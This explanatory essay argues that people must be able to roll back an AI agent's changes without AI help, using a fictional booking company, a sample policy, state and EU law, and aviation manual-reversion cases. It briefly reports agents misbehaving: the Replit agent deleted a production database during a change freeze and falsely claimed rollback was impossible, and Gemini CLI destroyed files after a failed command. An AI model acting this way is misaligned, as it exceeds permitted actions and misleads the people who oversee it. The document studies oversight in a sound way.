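# Keeping rollback within human capability in AI-run systems

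## What it means for people to be able to undo an AI's change

A rollback returns a system to a chosen earlier state after a change. Engineers plan rollbacks because new software versions can fail in ways that no test caught. Rollbacks are harder in an AI-run system, where AI makes and carries out operating changes while people supervise or are absent. An AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools) can make more changes in a minute than its supervisors can reverse in a day, and the obvious tool for reversing them is also AI. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) presented another agent as the "modern spin" on rollback. One safeguard against depending on that second agent is to require that every change an AI makes come with a rollback that people can carry out without AI.

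### One change and two actors

Suppose an AI agent takes a few seconds to rewrite 600 of a company's access permissions, which control what data each employee or program can read or change. If the new permissions prove wrong, the agent can restore the old ones in a few more seconds, provided it kept a copy. Three engineers who had to open each entry, look up the old value and type it in would need most of a day. In the meantime, some staff could not access their work, and others could read files that do not concern them.

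Calling this change "reversible" is incomplete without saying who can reverse it, with what, and by when. The agent can reverse it within seconds. The engineers can reverse it by hand within a day, which is of little use if the harm comes within an hour. With a saved copy and a script tested last month, they might do it much sooner.

Formal definitions of reversibility leave most of this out. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a work of planning theory, calls an action reversible if there is some way to undo all its effects, and "uniformly reversible" if a single sequence of steps undoes them regardless of the starting state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives an algebraic definition, in which an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Neither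 definition specifies who undoes the action or how long that takes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) does specify who or what undoes it, namely the agent's runtime, the software that executes the agent's actions. It defines a side effect as reversible if the runtime can use a recent snapshot to restore the prior state without outside coordination. Under that definition, the 600 permissions could be reversible even if all three engineers resigned.

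These definitions work well for helping software decide what an agent may do or revise. But a company that reads "reversible" in an agent's documentation as an assurance that its own staff can undo a change may be mistaken. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) comes closer to what staff need. It judges a change relative to a "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are under assessment, and sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state exists, the principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A company can apply this test twice, once with the agent as principal and once with the engineer on duty. The permissions may pass the first time and fail the second, for instance because only the agent's account can edit them.

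*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for emergencies in which AI agents fail or misbehave, recommends written manual procedures that list the required access credentials, expected completion times, and primary and backup contacts. These procedures are meant to keep a business running without its agents, which is a broader task than undoing one change, but instructions for undoing a change should list the same information.

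Public descriptions of agent systems seldom explain clearly how people can undo an agent's changes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and documents and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in 2 of them and a partial account in another 38. One person did most of the classifying, and many of the papers had other aims. The count also covers only public information, and companies may have arrangements that they do not publish.

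### An invented booking company

The company with the 600 permissions is fictitious. It sells flights and hotel rooms online and runs 40 services, which are separate programs that each do one job, such as searching, pricing, taking payment or sending confirmations. An AI agent, running on a model rented from an outside provider, makes about 120 changes a day to these services. The changes are new code, new settings, new permissions or alterations to a database. The three engineers on duty can see a list of the changes, but they wrote few of them and have read only some.

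### Rollback, compensation and roll forward

On Tuesday morning the agent installs a new version of the pricing service, and the prices come out wrong. If the engineers reinstall Monday's version, that is a rollback. They have to choose the earlier state carefully, because returning to it can erase *later work*, the legitimate changes that people or programs made after the AI's change.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the loss with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the test program then restored the whole file from an earlier copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which also takes account of changes made after the copy, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's in all four. Where both edits touched the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict unresolved.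 At the booking company, restoring Monday night's database to fix Tuesday's prices would delete every reservation customers made on Tuesday.

Some effects can't be reversed. If the agent cancels thirty hotel reservations by mistake and the hotels resell the rooms before anyone notices, the company can still find rooms elsewhere and pay the difference. This is *compensation*, a further action that makes up for a change without restoring the earlier state. The idea comes from database research. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, with a guarantee that either all of them complete or compensating transactions amend the part already done. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains how compensation differs from rollback. Compensation undoes effects "in a semantic manner", aims to preserve the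 work that others have since built on the mistaken transaction, and may end in a state that would never have arisen without the mistake.

Shi and DiFranzo say that a nonrefundable ticket, a cancelled reservation or an issued refund may call for compensation. They don't count a retry as recovery, because a second attempt at the same task leaves the first effect in place. In *Revisable by Design*, compensation succeeds if the resulting state is acceptable, and somebody has to decide whether it is. An engineer on duty may be technically able to pay thirty customers but have no authority to spend the money.

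To *roll forward* is to fix a fault by making a new change. If the agent's new payment code rounds yen amounts wrongly, the engineers can release a correction and keep the rest of the new version. Sometimes a new change is also partly a rollback. An outage that began on 12 November 2026 kept many users of Microsoft's Exchange Online from their email for almost 24 hours, and Microsoft (2026) traced it to a latent Windows defect in its gateway servers. The defect had arrived with a fix first deployed in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and the normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that old. Engineers instead developed an update that returned the connection-handling code to an earlier stable state. This effectively rolled back one component, but people had to prepare new software during the outage to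 do it. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reported that Microsoft had ruled out AI tools as a cause, so the case is evidence about undoing old changes but not about AI-made changes in particular.

### Baselines and unaided work

A rollback returns the system to a *baseline*, a saved, complete version that people have shown they can restore and run. A copy of the pricing code without its settings does not qualify, nor does a complete copy that nobody has ever started up. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) illustrates what a complete version of an agent can include: the prior configuration, tool and interface versions, feature flags (switches that turn functions on and off), routing state, and any migration steps needed to restore service.

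Even a copy that starts without trouble can be a poor choice for a rollback. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot may contain a document that failed validation or a plan whose assumptions are out of date. At the booking company, a baseline might be Sunday night's copy of all 40 services, with their settings and data, that the engineers have started on spare machines, checked for known faults and used to take a test booking.

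*Unaided* means without any AI model. The engineers may use database consoles, version control and *fixed scripts*, which are programs that do the same listed steps each time and that a person has read and tested beforehand. It does not matter who wrote the script, so running one that the agent drafted in March and an engineer read and tested in April counts as unaided work. Using a chat assistant that proposes commands during the emergency does not. Because its steps never vary, a fixed script can work alone only on changes that planning theorists call uniformly reversible, meaning that the same steps undo them whatever the earlier state was. Overwriting 600 permissions is not such a change, because the old values differed from entry to entry. A script can restore them only by reading them from a saved list.

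A *human-executable rollback*, then, is a rollback that the staff actually on duty can complete unaided in the time available.

### Undoing a change and repairing it

Undoing a change means returning to a version people already have, whereas repairing it requires working out what is wrong with the new one. Suppose the agent has rewritten the whole pricing service, no engineer has read the new code, and some rooms now sell for nothing. To repair the service, engineers would have to search thousands of unfamiliar lines for the fault while the company loses money. They can roll it back without knowing why the new code fails, as long as they know which change to remove, where the previous version is and how to install it. A company can therefore reasonably require that people be able to roll back an AI's changes, even where it would be unrealistic to expect them to understand everything the AI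 builds.

People still need some understanding to undo a change. Somebody has to connect the problem with the change that caused it. In the Microsoft outage, users began to lose service at 16:20 UTC, according to IBTimes UK. The company did not establish until 19:20, on El Cronista's timeline, that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic. The new version may also have altered the data. If the rewritten pricing service stores prices in a new format, Monday's code cannot read Tuesday's records, and the engineers must restore the saved data or convert the new records back.

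An undo command may work fully only under certain conditions. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented undo for a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of code. In ordinary cases, it restored everything they measured. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, it restored the files but lost the markers that recorded the merge. An engineer can avoid that loss without understanding the new code, but only if somebody has already tried the undo in the same circumstances.

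Reversing an agent's steps is riskier than restoring a saved copy, because it depends on an accurate record of those steps. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and the move commands then destroyed the files one after another. When the user asked the agent to reverse the move, it could not, because its record placed the files in a folder that had never existed. The user could have recovered the files from a copy made before the move, without knowing what had gone wrong.

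### When the AI cannot help

Usually the agent, or a simpler automatic mechanism, will be available and faster than people. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends automatic recovery from common failures because manual-only recovery "scales poorly" and can turn routine degradations into incidents. That is a good argument against relying on people first, but it is weaker when automatic help is unavailable. These periods vary widely in length and in whether a second AI could step in.

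An outage at the provider is the simplest case. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) records that errors began at 14:00 UTC on 29 September 2026. A second fault then kept many users from signing in or starting sessions with the company's coding agent, and most services were back by 14:59. For many faulty changes, waiting an hour would be better than doing a day of manual work. The disruptions of 13 November lasted longer. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that they ran from 9:58 to 11:58 and from 13:09 to 15:38 UTC, so both fell within the Microsoft outage. Anthropic did not attribute its outages to Microsoft's, and the overlap may be coincidence, but a company that relied on both could have lost its email and its agent in the same hours.

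Outages can also stop an agent partway through a change. During an earlier disruption, Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* quoted a user who expected people with agent workflows running to "find their work undone in the morning". If the booking company's agent stopped after changing 250 of the 600 permissions, the engineers would first have to find out which entries it had changed.

A second provider's model is a reasonable backup during an outage. With more preparation, it can also take over when a provider permanently retires a model or ends a customer's access to it. Even if the provider gives notice, nobody can assume that the replacement will carry out the old model's rollback instructions correctly until somebody has tested it.

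A compromised or distrusted model is more awkward to deal with because it is still running. An intruder may control it, or it may have made the faulty change itself, and in either case its report of the damage is suspect. Vanlightly describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes, then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin rolled the database back anyway and recovered his data.

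If operators stop trusting an AI, they may have to work without it for longer than an ordinary outage would last. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that uses chemical plants as its example, proposes that operators switch the AI off, or limit it to giving advice, when security staff suspect tampering or when its recommendations conflict with what operators observe. They would restore its authority only after finding the root cause and validating the data and models. The AI would therefore be unavailable for as long as the investigation takes, and the essay suggests that institutions prove they can run without it for 72 hours. That figure is a proposed test length and isn't based on a survey of real incidents.

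Staff may also cut off a network deliberately, usually to contain an intrusion. The booking company rents its model, so closing the outside connections would cut off the agent and any second provider's model. Staff could still reach a model on the company's own machines, but they would have to be willing to trust those machines before finding the intruder. Without a model they could reach and trust, the three engineers would have to restore 600 permissions from their consoles, using whatever copies and scripts they could access.

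## Writing the requirement, and what laws and official guidance ask

Suppose the booking company's policy contains the sentence "rollback is available for all AI changes". The company could satisfy it with an undo command that only the agent can run, a backup that nobody has ever restored, or one engineer who knows how to reverse a database change but is on holiday. The sentence names no people, tools or deadline, so an auditor would have nothing to test.

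A requirement that an auditor can test has to name the changes it covers, the people who must undo them, the tools they may use and the time they have. It also has to define the restored state and specify what proof must exist before the change and who may grant an exception.

### A full wording for the booking company

The company could replace that sentence with the following rule.

1. This rule covers every change that the agent makes to code, settings, permissions or data in the 40 live services, whether directly or through another program.
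2. Any three engineers on the duty rota must be able to undo the change without help from the agent, its provider or anyone off duty.
3. They may use consoles, version control, saved copies and fixed scripts, but no AI model. Every tool must work while the agent's accounts and the connection to its provider are cut off.
4. They must finish within one hour of the first alert or complaint if the change affects payments, prices or permissions, and within eight hours otherwise.
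5. The rollback is complete when each affected service runs from the baseline named in the change record, a test booking succeeds, and the engineers have kept or re-entered all later work.
6. Before the agent installs a change, the change record must name a timed rehearsal from the past 90 days. In that rehearsal, three engineers from the rota must have undone a change of the same type under these conditions, starting from an alert.
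7. Only the head of operations may grant an exception. It must be in writing, come before the change, cover one change only, and state what staff will do if the change fails.

The time limits and the 90 days are examples. A company would base its own limits on how quickly each kind of fault does serious harm.

The rule would block the agent from rewriting 600 permissions, because three engineers working by hand would need most of a day to restore the old ones, and the limit for permissions is one hour. The change could go ahead if the agent first saved the old values to a list and engineers had recently rehearsed restoring such a list with a fixed script.

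The time limit runs from the first alert or complaint because diagnosis can take longer than the rollback. Diagnosis took about three hours in the Exchange Online outage, and a limit that ran from the decision to roll back would not count those hours. The condition on later work stops engineers from meeting the deadline by restoring an old database and erasing the reservations made since.

The company can't rehearse every change separately. The agent makes about 120 changes a day. If each rehearsal took one engineer 20 minutes, the rehearsals would take 40 hours a day, and three engineers on eight-hour shifts have only 24. A rehearsal of the same *type* of change therefore satisfies the rule, but people could disagree about which changes are the same type. For example, restoring 600 permissions in 20 minutes is weak evidence that the same people could restore 60,000 in an hour. The company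 would need a written list of types with size limits, and an engineer, rather than the agent, should decide which type a new kind of change belongs to.

Some changes, such as cancelling a hotel reservation, cannot satisfy the rule because nobody can guarantee to reverse them. Each such change needs an exception, and the head of operations would have to state in advance how the company would compensate the customer. If she grants fifty exceptions a week, the rule restricts little, but the company can see this from the written records.

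An auditor could test compliance in an afternoon. She would take ten changes from last week's list and look up the baseline and rehearsal in each record. Then she would disable the agent's account on a spare copy of the system and ask the engineers on duty that day to undo one of the ten.

### Stopping the AI, working without it and undoing its changes

Laws and official guidance on AI are rarely this specific, and many concern a different ability. People may need to stop an AI, run the system without it, or undo what it has already changed, and a rule can require any one of these abilities without the other two.

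An incident at an Australian gym shows the difference between stopping an AI system and undoing its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Switching the assistant off would have kept it from removing anyone else, and staff could then have managed the list by hand, but the customer would still have been missing from it. To put her back in the right place, staff would have needed a record of the earlier list and permission to edit the current one.

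A company that depends on AI needs all three abilities, usually in that order. The booking company's engineers would have to stop the agent before restoring the 600 permissions, because otherwise it might change them again. If the agent also handled new requests for access, somebody would have to process those by hand until the company trusted the agent again.

### Montana and the right-to-compute bills

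Montana's legislators considered the first two duties and then dropped them. Senate Bill 212, which became the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), mainly limits the government's power to restrict the private use of computers. As introduced, it also covered critical infrastructure fully or partly controlled by an AI system. That version required the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI, to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer also had to adopt a plan for continuing operations without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year.

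That version required a stop and a return to human operation, with a yearly test, but it did not require undoing past changes. Operators at a water plant could have taken back control of the pumps with every dosing setting the AI had changed still in place.

An auditor would also have struggled to apply "a reasonable amount of time". The vagueness is partly understandable, because state law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure, from power plants to telecommunications networks, and a single time limit would be wrong for most of them. A law can instead require each operator to set its own limit in writing and show by a test that its staff can meet it.

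The act the Montana Legislature passed contains neither duty. A deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system", and the policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A deployer could include a shutdown or rollback procedure, but the act does not require one. Because the policy is due only after deployment, an AI system could be controlling a plant before any policy exists. The policy requirement is now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), and a plan prepared to meet federal requirements satisfies it.

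The act also covers fewer systems than the bill did. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), which traces the removal of the shutdown duty, notes that the act requires the policy only where the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The act does not define that phrase, and it exempts many routine tasks.

Some accounts mistakenly attribute provisions from the earlier draft to the law. Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute moves forward in other states* (2026) lists a shutdown mechanism among the law's requirements, and Palmetto Promise Institute's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* lists override mechanisms that return control to humans. The enacted text has neither, so anyone citing Montana as a precedent for human control should check which version they are quoting.

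The act may even make a rollback law harder to pass. Any government restriction on the private use of computing must now be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. A rule that forbids an AI system to make changes people cannot undo would arguably count as such a restriction. The bill as introduced listed the return of infrastructure to human control as a compelling interest, but the enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a rollback rule, but it would carry the burden of proof. The act limits governments and does not restrict companies' own policies.

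The right-to-compute bills that followed in other states did not restore the shutdown duty. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as reported by a House committee, requires a risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period after it, but has no provision for stopping the AI or returning to human control. The title of the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) likewise mentions only risk management policies.

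The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026), as introduced, would require deployers to review their policies every year and file a signed statement that they complied. In return, the bill would shield them from some damages claims under state law. It covered only AI that controls a facility "without contemporaneous human oversight", so a deployer could avoid these requirements by having a person supervise the AI, even if that person could not undo anything it did.

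New Hampshire's bill put no duty on deployers. In the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), the risk management policy is one of the interests that could justify a government restriction. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, treats it the same way. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent to interim study. Arizona enacted a related law in 2025, but MultiState describes it as only preventing local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home.

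A right to compute can coexist with a duty to keep people in control. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue for laws establishing this right but accept that states can require "human override mechanisms" for AI in especially sensitive settings.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

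Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to stop the system, but it only partly covers undoing what the system has done. People must be able to reverse an *output*, such as a decision or a recommendation. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, a bank employee can reverse the decision by approving the loan. Reversal is less clear when an agent rewrites 600 permissions and other programs then act on the new values. An employee can reject the agent's decision, but the old values may be gone. Article 14 does not specify how many of a decision's consequences a reversal must undo, set a deadline for the reversal, or require that people be able to carry it out without AI.

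The article also does not require organisations to be able to return to manual operation, although the people in charge must be able to decide not to use the system.

None of this applies yet. The EU had set 2 August 2026 as the general date for high-risk systems, but postponed it through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, employment and credit assessment. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, they start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2), which an operator would also need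 to check. The booking company's agent maintains software for selling travel, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

### Guidance for industrial plants and for agents

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a water plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in such systems from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, including Australia's.

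The agencies' main concern is keeping the plant running when the AI fails. In their section on failsafes, they recommend mechanisms that let an AI system "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". They say operators should add the new ways a plant can fail because of AI to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. They also say incident plans should include steps for responding to an attack on the AI. The section does not explain how to reverse changes the AI made before it failed.

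Elsewhere the agencies say that every AI-enabled process should have a failsafe that returns it to "traditional automation or manual" operation. They also say operators should set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard. Because conventional automation counts, operators at a water plant would not have to turn valves by hand if an ordinary controller could do it. The guidance gives no time limit for the switch.

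Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise buyers to have vendors specify in the contract the conditions under which AI features can be switched off, and to keep the operator in control of the switch. Buyers should also ask, before an outage occurs, whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

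The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest clear operating procedures for all work, and training in checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings or the operator's own senses. That training would help staff notice a wrong output more than it would prepare them to run the plant for a day without AI. The guidance does not call for timed practice at running the plant that way.

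The closest the agencies come to addressing undoing is to recommend maintaining either a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup. A baseline is similar to a known good state, but people must also have shown that they can restore it. The agencies also advise operators to log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, which would make it much easier to find which changes to undo. The document does not specify who should restore the system or how quickly, or require operators to show that staff can do it unaided. It supports all three duties to some degree, but is most thorough on returning to operation without AI.

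Official advice on AI agents in general has since come closer to stating a duty to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American and other partner agencies, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned review, audit and, "where necessary", reversal in a notice of 24 July 2026 that refers readers to this guidance. The notice also recommended mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. A company that copied the wording on reversal into its own policy would still have to name the engineers, tools and deadline before an auditor could test compliance.

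## Deciding which people must manage it: manual reversion in aviation

The booking company's rule requires that any three engineers on the duty rota be able to undo a change, but it does not specify how capable the company may assume those engineers are. If the head of operations times each rehearsal with her three best people, almost every change will pass.

Aviation regulators had to settle the same question for aircraft whose powered or automatic controls fail. On some aircraft, the pilots then switch to controlling the aircraft by their own force or direct input, which is called *manual reversion*. Regulators limit the skill and strength this may require, and state some of the limits in pounds of force.

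### Flying a 737 without hydraulic power

On a Boeing 737, steel cables run from the pilots' controls to hydraulic actuators, which use fluid under pressure to move the control surfaces. The elevators at the tail pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft. Two hydraulic systems supply the actuators, and either one is enough. If both fail, the pilot can still move the elevators and ailerons through the cables, but has to supply all the force. The rudder lacks this manual reversion, so a standby hydraulic system moves it instead.

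The force depends on the hinge moment *H*, the turning effect of the air on a surface about its hinge:

*H* = *C* × ½ρ*V*² × *S* × *c*

Here ρ is the density of the air, *V* the airspeed, *S* the area of the surface and *c* its width from front to back. *C* is a coefficient that depends mainly on the surface's shape and angle. Doubling the speed quadruples the force. The force grows even faster with size, because *S* × *c* grows with the cube of length, so an aircraft 50% larger in every dimension needs about 3.4 times the force. This is one reason manual reversion became rare on large airliners.

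Pilots also have to *trim* the aircraft, which means adjusting it to hold its attitude without a constant push or pull on the column. They do this by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail with the elevators hinged to its back. An electric motor normally turns the screw that sets the tilt. With the motor off, the pilots fold out a handle on a wheel beside their seats and turn the screw through a cable. Each turn of the wheel tilts the stabiliser by only a small fraction of a degree.

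### The pilot whom the rules assume

The US rule on airliner controls is section 25.671 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The earlier version, in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Sec. 25.671 General* (2022), required an aircraft to be able to fly and land safely after certain control failures "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". The FAA rewrote the section in August 2024. In the current text, as CustomsMobile's *§ 25.671* reproduces it, those words apply only to the failure of all engines.

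For other control failures, the human standard now comes from the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.671-1, *Control Systems* (2024). The rule still requires "continued safe flight and landing", which the circular defines as controlled flight and a landing at an airport without exceptional pilot skill or strength. It defines "exceptional" as beyond the average pilot's capabilities. The circular is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way to show compliance. But the FAA's *Human Factors* page lists more than a dozen rules for large airliners that bar designs needing exceptional skill, alertness, strength or similar capabilities.

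Roughly half of all pilots are weaker than the average one, so "average" is too loose a standard for a safety limit. Section 25.143 therefore sets maximum forces for conventional wheel-type controls. The figures below come from the June 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

| Control | Short effort, two hands | Short effort, one hand | Prolonged effort |
|---|---|---|---|
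| Pitch (nose up or down) | 75 lb | 50 lb | 10 lb |
| Roll | 50 lb | 25 lb | 5 lb |
| Yaw (rudder pedals) | 150 lb, by foot | – | 20 lb, by foot |

A pilot may have to pull with up to 75 pounds of force for a short time, but only up to 10 pounds for a long time. After a control failure, the circular allows 1.5 times these forces, or 112.5 and 15 pounds for pitch. The FAA has typically taken "short" to mean the time needed to change the trim or the aircraft's configuration, such as its flaps. It accepts a longer period where two pilots can share the work.

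Under the circular, manufacturers should also allow for the time a pilot takes to recognise a failure, react and operate any disconnect switch. Above 1,000 feet, the reaction alone counts as one second if the pilot is flying by hand and three seconds if the autopilot is flying. An engineer who has been supervising an agent is like the pilot on autopilot, which is one more reason to time a rollback from the first alert.

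The manufacturer shows that the aircraft remains manageable by demonstrating specific manoeuvres, including steady turns at 30 degrees of bank in both directions and a landing flare in a crosswind of up to 10 knots. The circular also calls for a pilot to assess how the aircraft handles, but that assessment does not override the results of the manoeuvres. A company could similarly ask its engineers whether a rollback looks manageable, then time them performing it regardless of their answer.

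### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, according to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019). A faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. This triggered MCAS, a program that could tilt the stabiliser without any command from the pilots, and MCAS pushed the nose down.

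The pilots pulled on the column and used the electric trim switches, but this countered only part of the movement. After MCAS had acted twice, they cut off power to the trim motor. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, this stopped MCAS but left only the hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser. The crew then had to undo the rest of MCAS's change by hand.

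The pilots of ET-AVJ could not turn the trim wheel by hand. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit recording from the final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). After a sound like the handles being extended, both pilots strained at the wheel and remarked that it was not working.

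The preliminary report did not settle why. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* noted that the crew might not have known how to use the wheel, or the aircraft might have been flying too fast for them to turn it. Later tests, described in the interim report and quoted in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, favoured the second explanation. Testers graded the wheel from A (not movable) to D (movable for two turns with some difficulty). At about the trim setting of the accident flight, they graded it B even at 220 knots, meaning they could not complete one turn.

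The crew was flying much faster than that, above the aircraft's normal limit of about 340 knots. According to the hinge moment formula, air loads at 340 knots are 2.4 times those at 220, other things being equal. Pulling on the column also made the wheel harder to turn, and the further the stabiliser was out of position, the harder the pilots had to pull to stay level. FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* likewise reported scenarios in which pilots struggled to trim by hand or could not do it at all. Nobody measured the force in the cockpit that day, but not knowing the technique is unlikely to be the only reason the crew failed.

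BEA, the French accident investigation authority, put more weight on the crew, listing "inappropriate" crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS in its one-line account of the accident. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* says BEA faulted the pilots for not reducing thrust, which let the aircraft accelerate until manual control became extremely difficult, and for barely discussing what was happening.

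Slowing down would certainly have helped, although the result at 220 knots suggests it might not have been enough. Two qualified pilots could plausibly forget to reduce thrust while false warnings are sounding and the nose is being forced down. If only a crew that remembers can use the wheel, it arguably requires more than average skill.

The flight data show electric trim inputs again about half a minute before the end of the flight, so the crew had most likely turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived, reaching 500 knots according to AVweb. Anyone who plans to rely on a manual fallback should worry that staff who find it too hard may switch the distrusted system back on.

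Certification did include a test for an aircraft out of trim. The eCFR's *§ 25.255 Out-of-trim characteristics* requires that a pilot be able to recover from excessive speed with no more than 125 pounds of force. If the recovery uses trim, the manufacturer must show that the trim can still move the nose up under load. But the test starts from three seconds of trim movement, or from the largest trim error the autopilot can sustain if that is greater. MCAS could run for about nine seconds at a time and then repeat, and even a sensible limit on force gives little protection if the test starts from too small a fault.

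Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reviewed the new design. Pilots also had to practise manual trim in a simulator before flying the MAX again, and the revised checklist included notes that the wheel is easier to turn at lower speed and that both pilots can turn it together. Boeing kept the wheel, and the main remedy was to make the automation's changes small enough for people to counter. The FAA traces the 2024 rewrite of section 25.671 to recommendations from 2001, so it was not simply a response to the crash.

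Some trim failures leave an aircraft that a pilot of ordinary strength can still fly. In June 2021 the pitch trim of an Embraer 170 failed on descent to Birmingham, probably because water had frozen in the mechanism. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported that the pilot needed more force than normal but flew a stable approach with both hands on the yoke and landed safely.

### United 232

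On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The DC-10 had no manual reversion, so the pilots could no longer move any of the main control surfaces. They had no procedure for this because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need one.

The crew steered with the two remaining engines, giving one engine more thrust than the other to turn and adjusting both to climb or descend. An off-duty DC-10 training captain travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

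The US National Transportation Safety Board then had other DC-10 pilots, including airline captains and test pilots, attempt the same approach in a simulator. According to its 1990 accident report, they could control the speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but found it virtually impossible to control all of them at once. The board concluded that the damaged DC-10 could be flown but not successfully landed on a runway, and that training crews for such a landing would not help. It also said the crew's performance had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

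These trials are more useful than the flight itself for setting a standard, because they show that other qualified pilots could not be expected to land safely using engine thrust. The flight had 184 survivors, but that was the achievement of one unusually strong team on one occasion, and an airline that looked only at the survivors might wrongly conclude that thrust is a workable backup. After the accident, the manufacturer modified the DC-10's hydraulics so that damage at the tail would not drain every system. The FAA's current circular gives manufacturers no credit for manoeuvring by uneven thrust, although it allows pilots to use such thrust to hold the aircraft steady once they have recovered.

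A company can make the same mistake with a rollback. If an engineer once rebuilt a damaged database from memory over a weekend, her colleagues may count on her doing it again. They should instead ask three other engineers to restore the same damaged copy. If all three fail, the company needs a better way to restore the database, and more training in the old method may not help.

### Replacing human strength with independent computers

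Many later aircraft are fly-by-wire, which means that computers read the pilots' inputs and send electrical commands to the actuators. Designers largely dropped mechanical reversion from most of these aircraft, although early ones kept some of it. The Airbus A320, for example, has mechanical links to the stabiliser and rudder.

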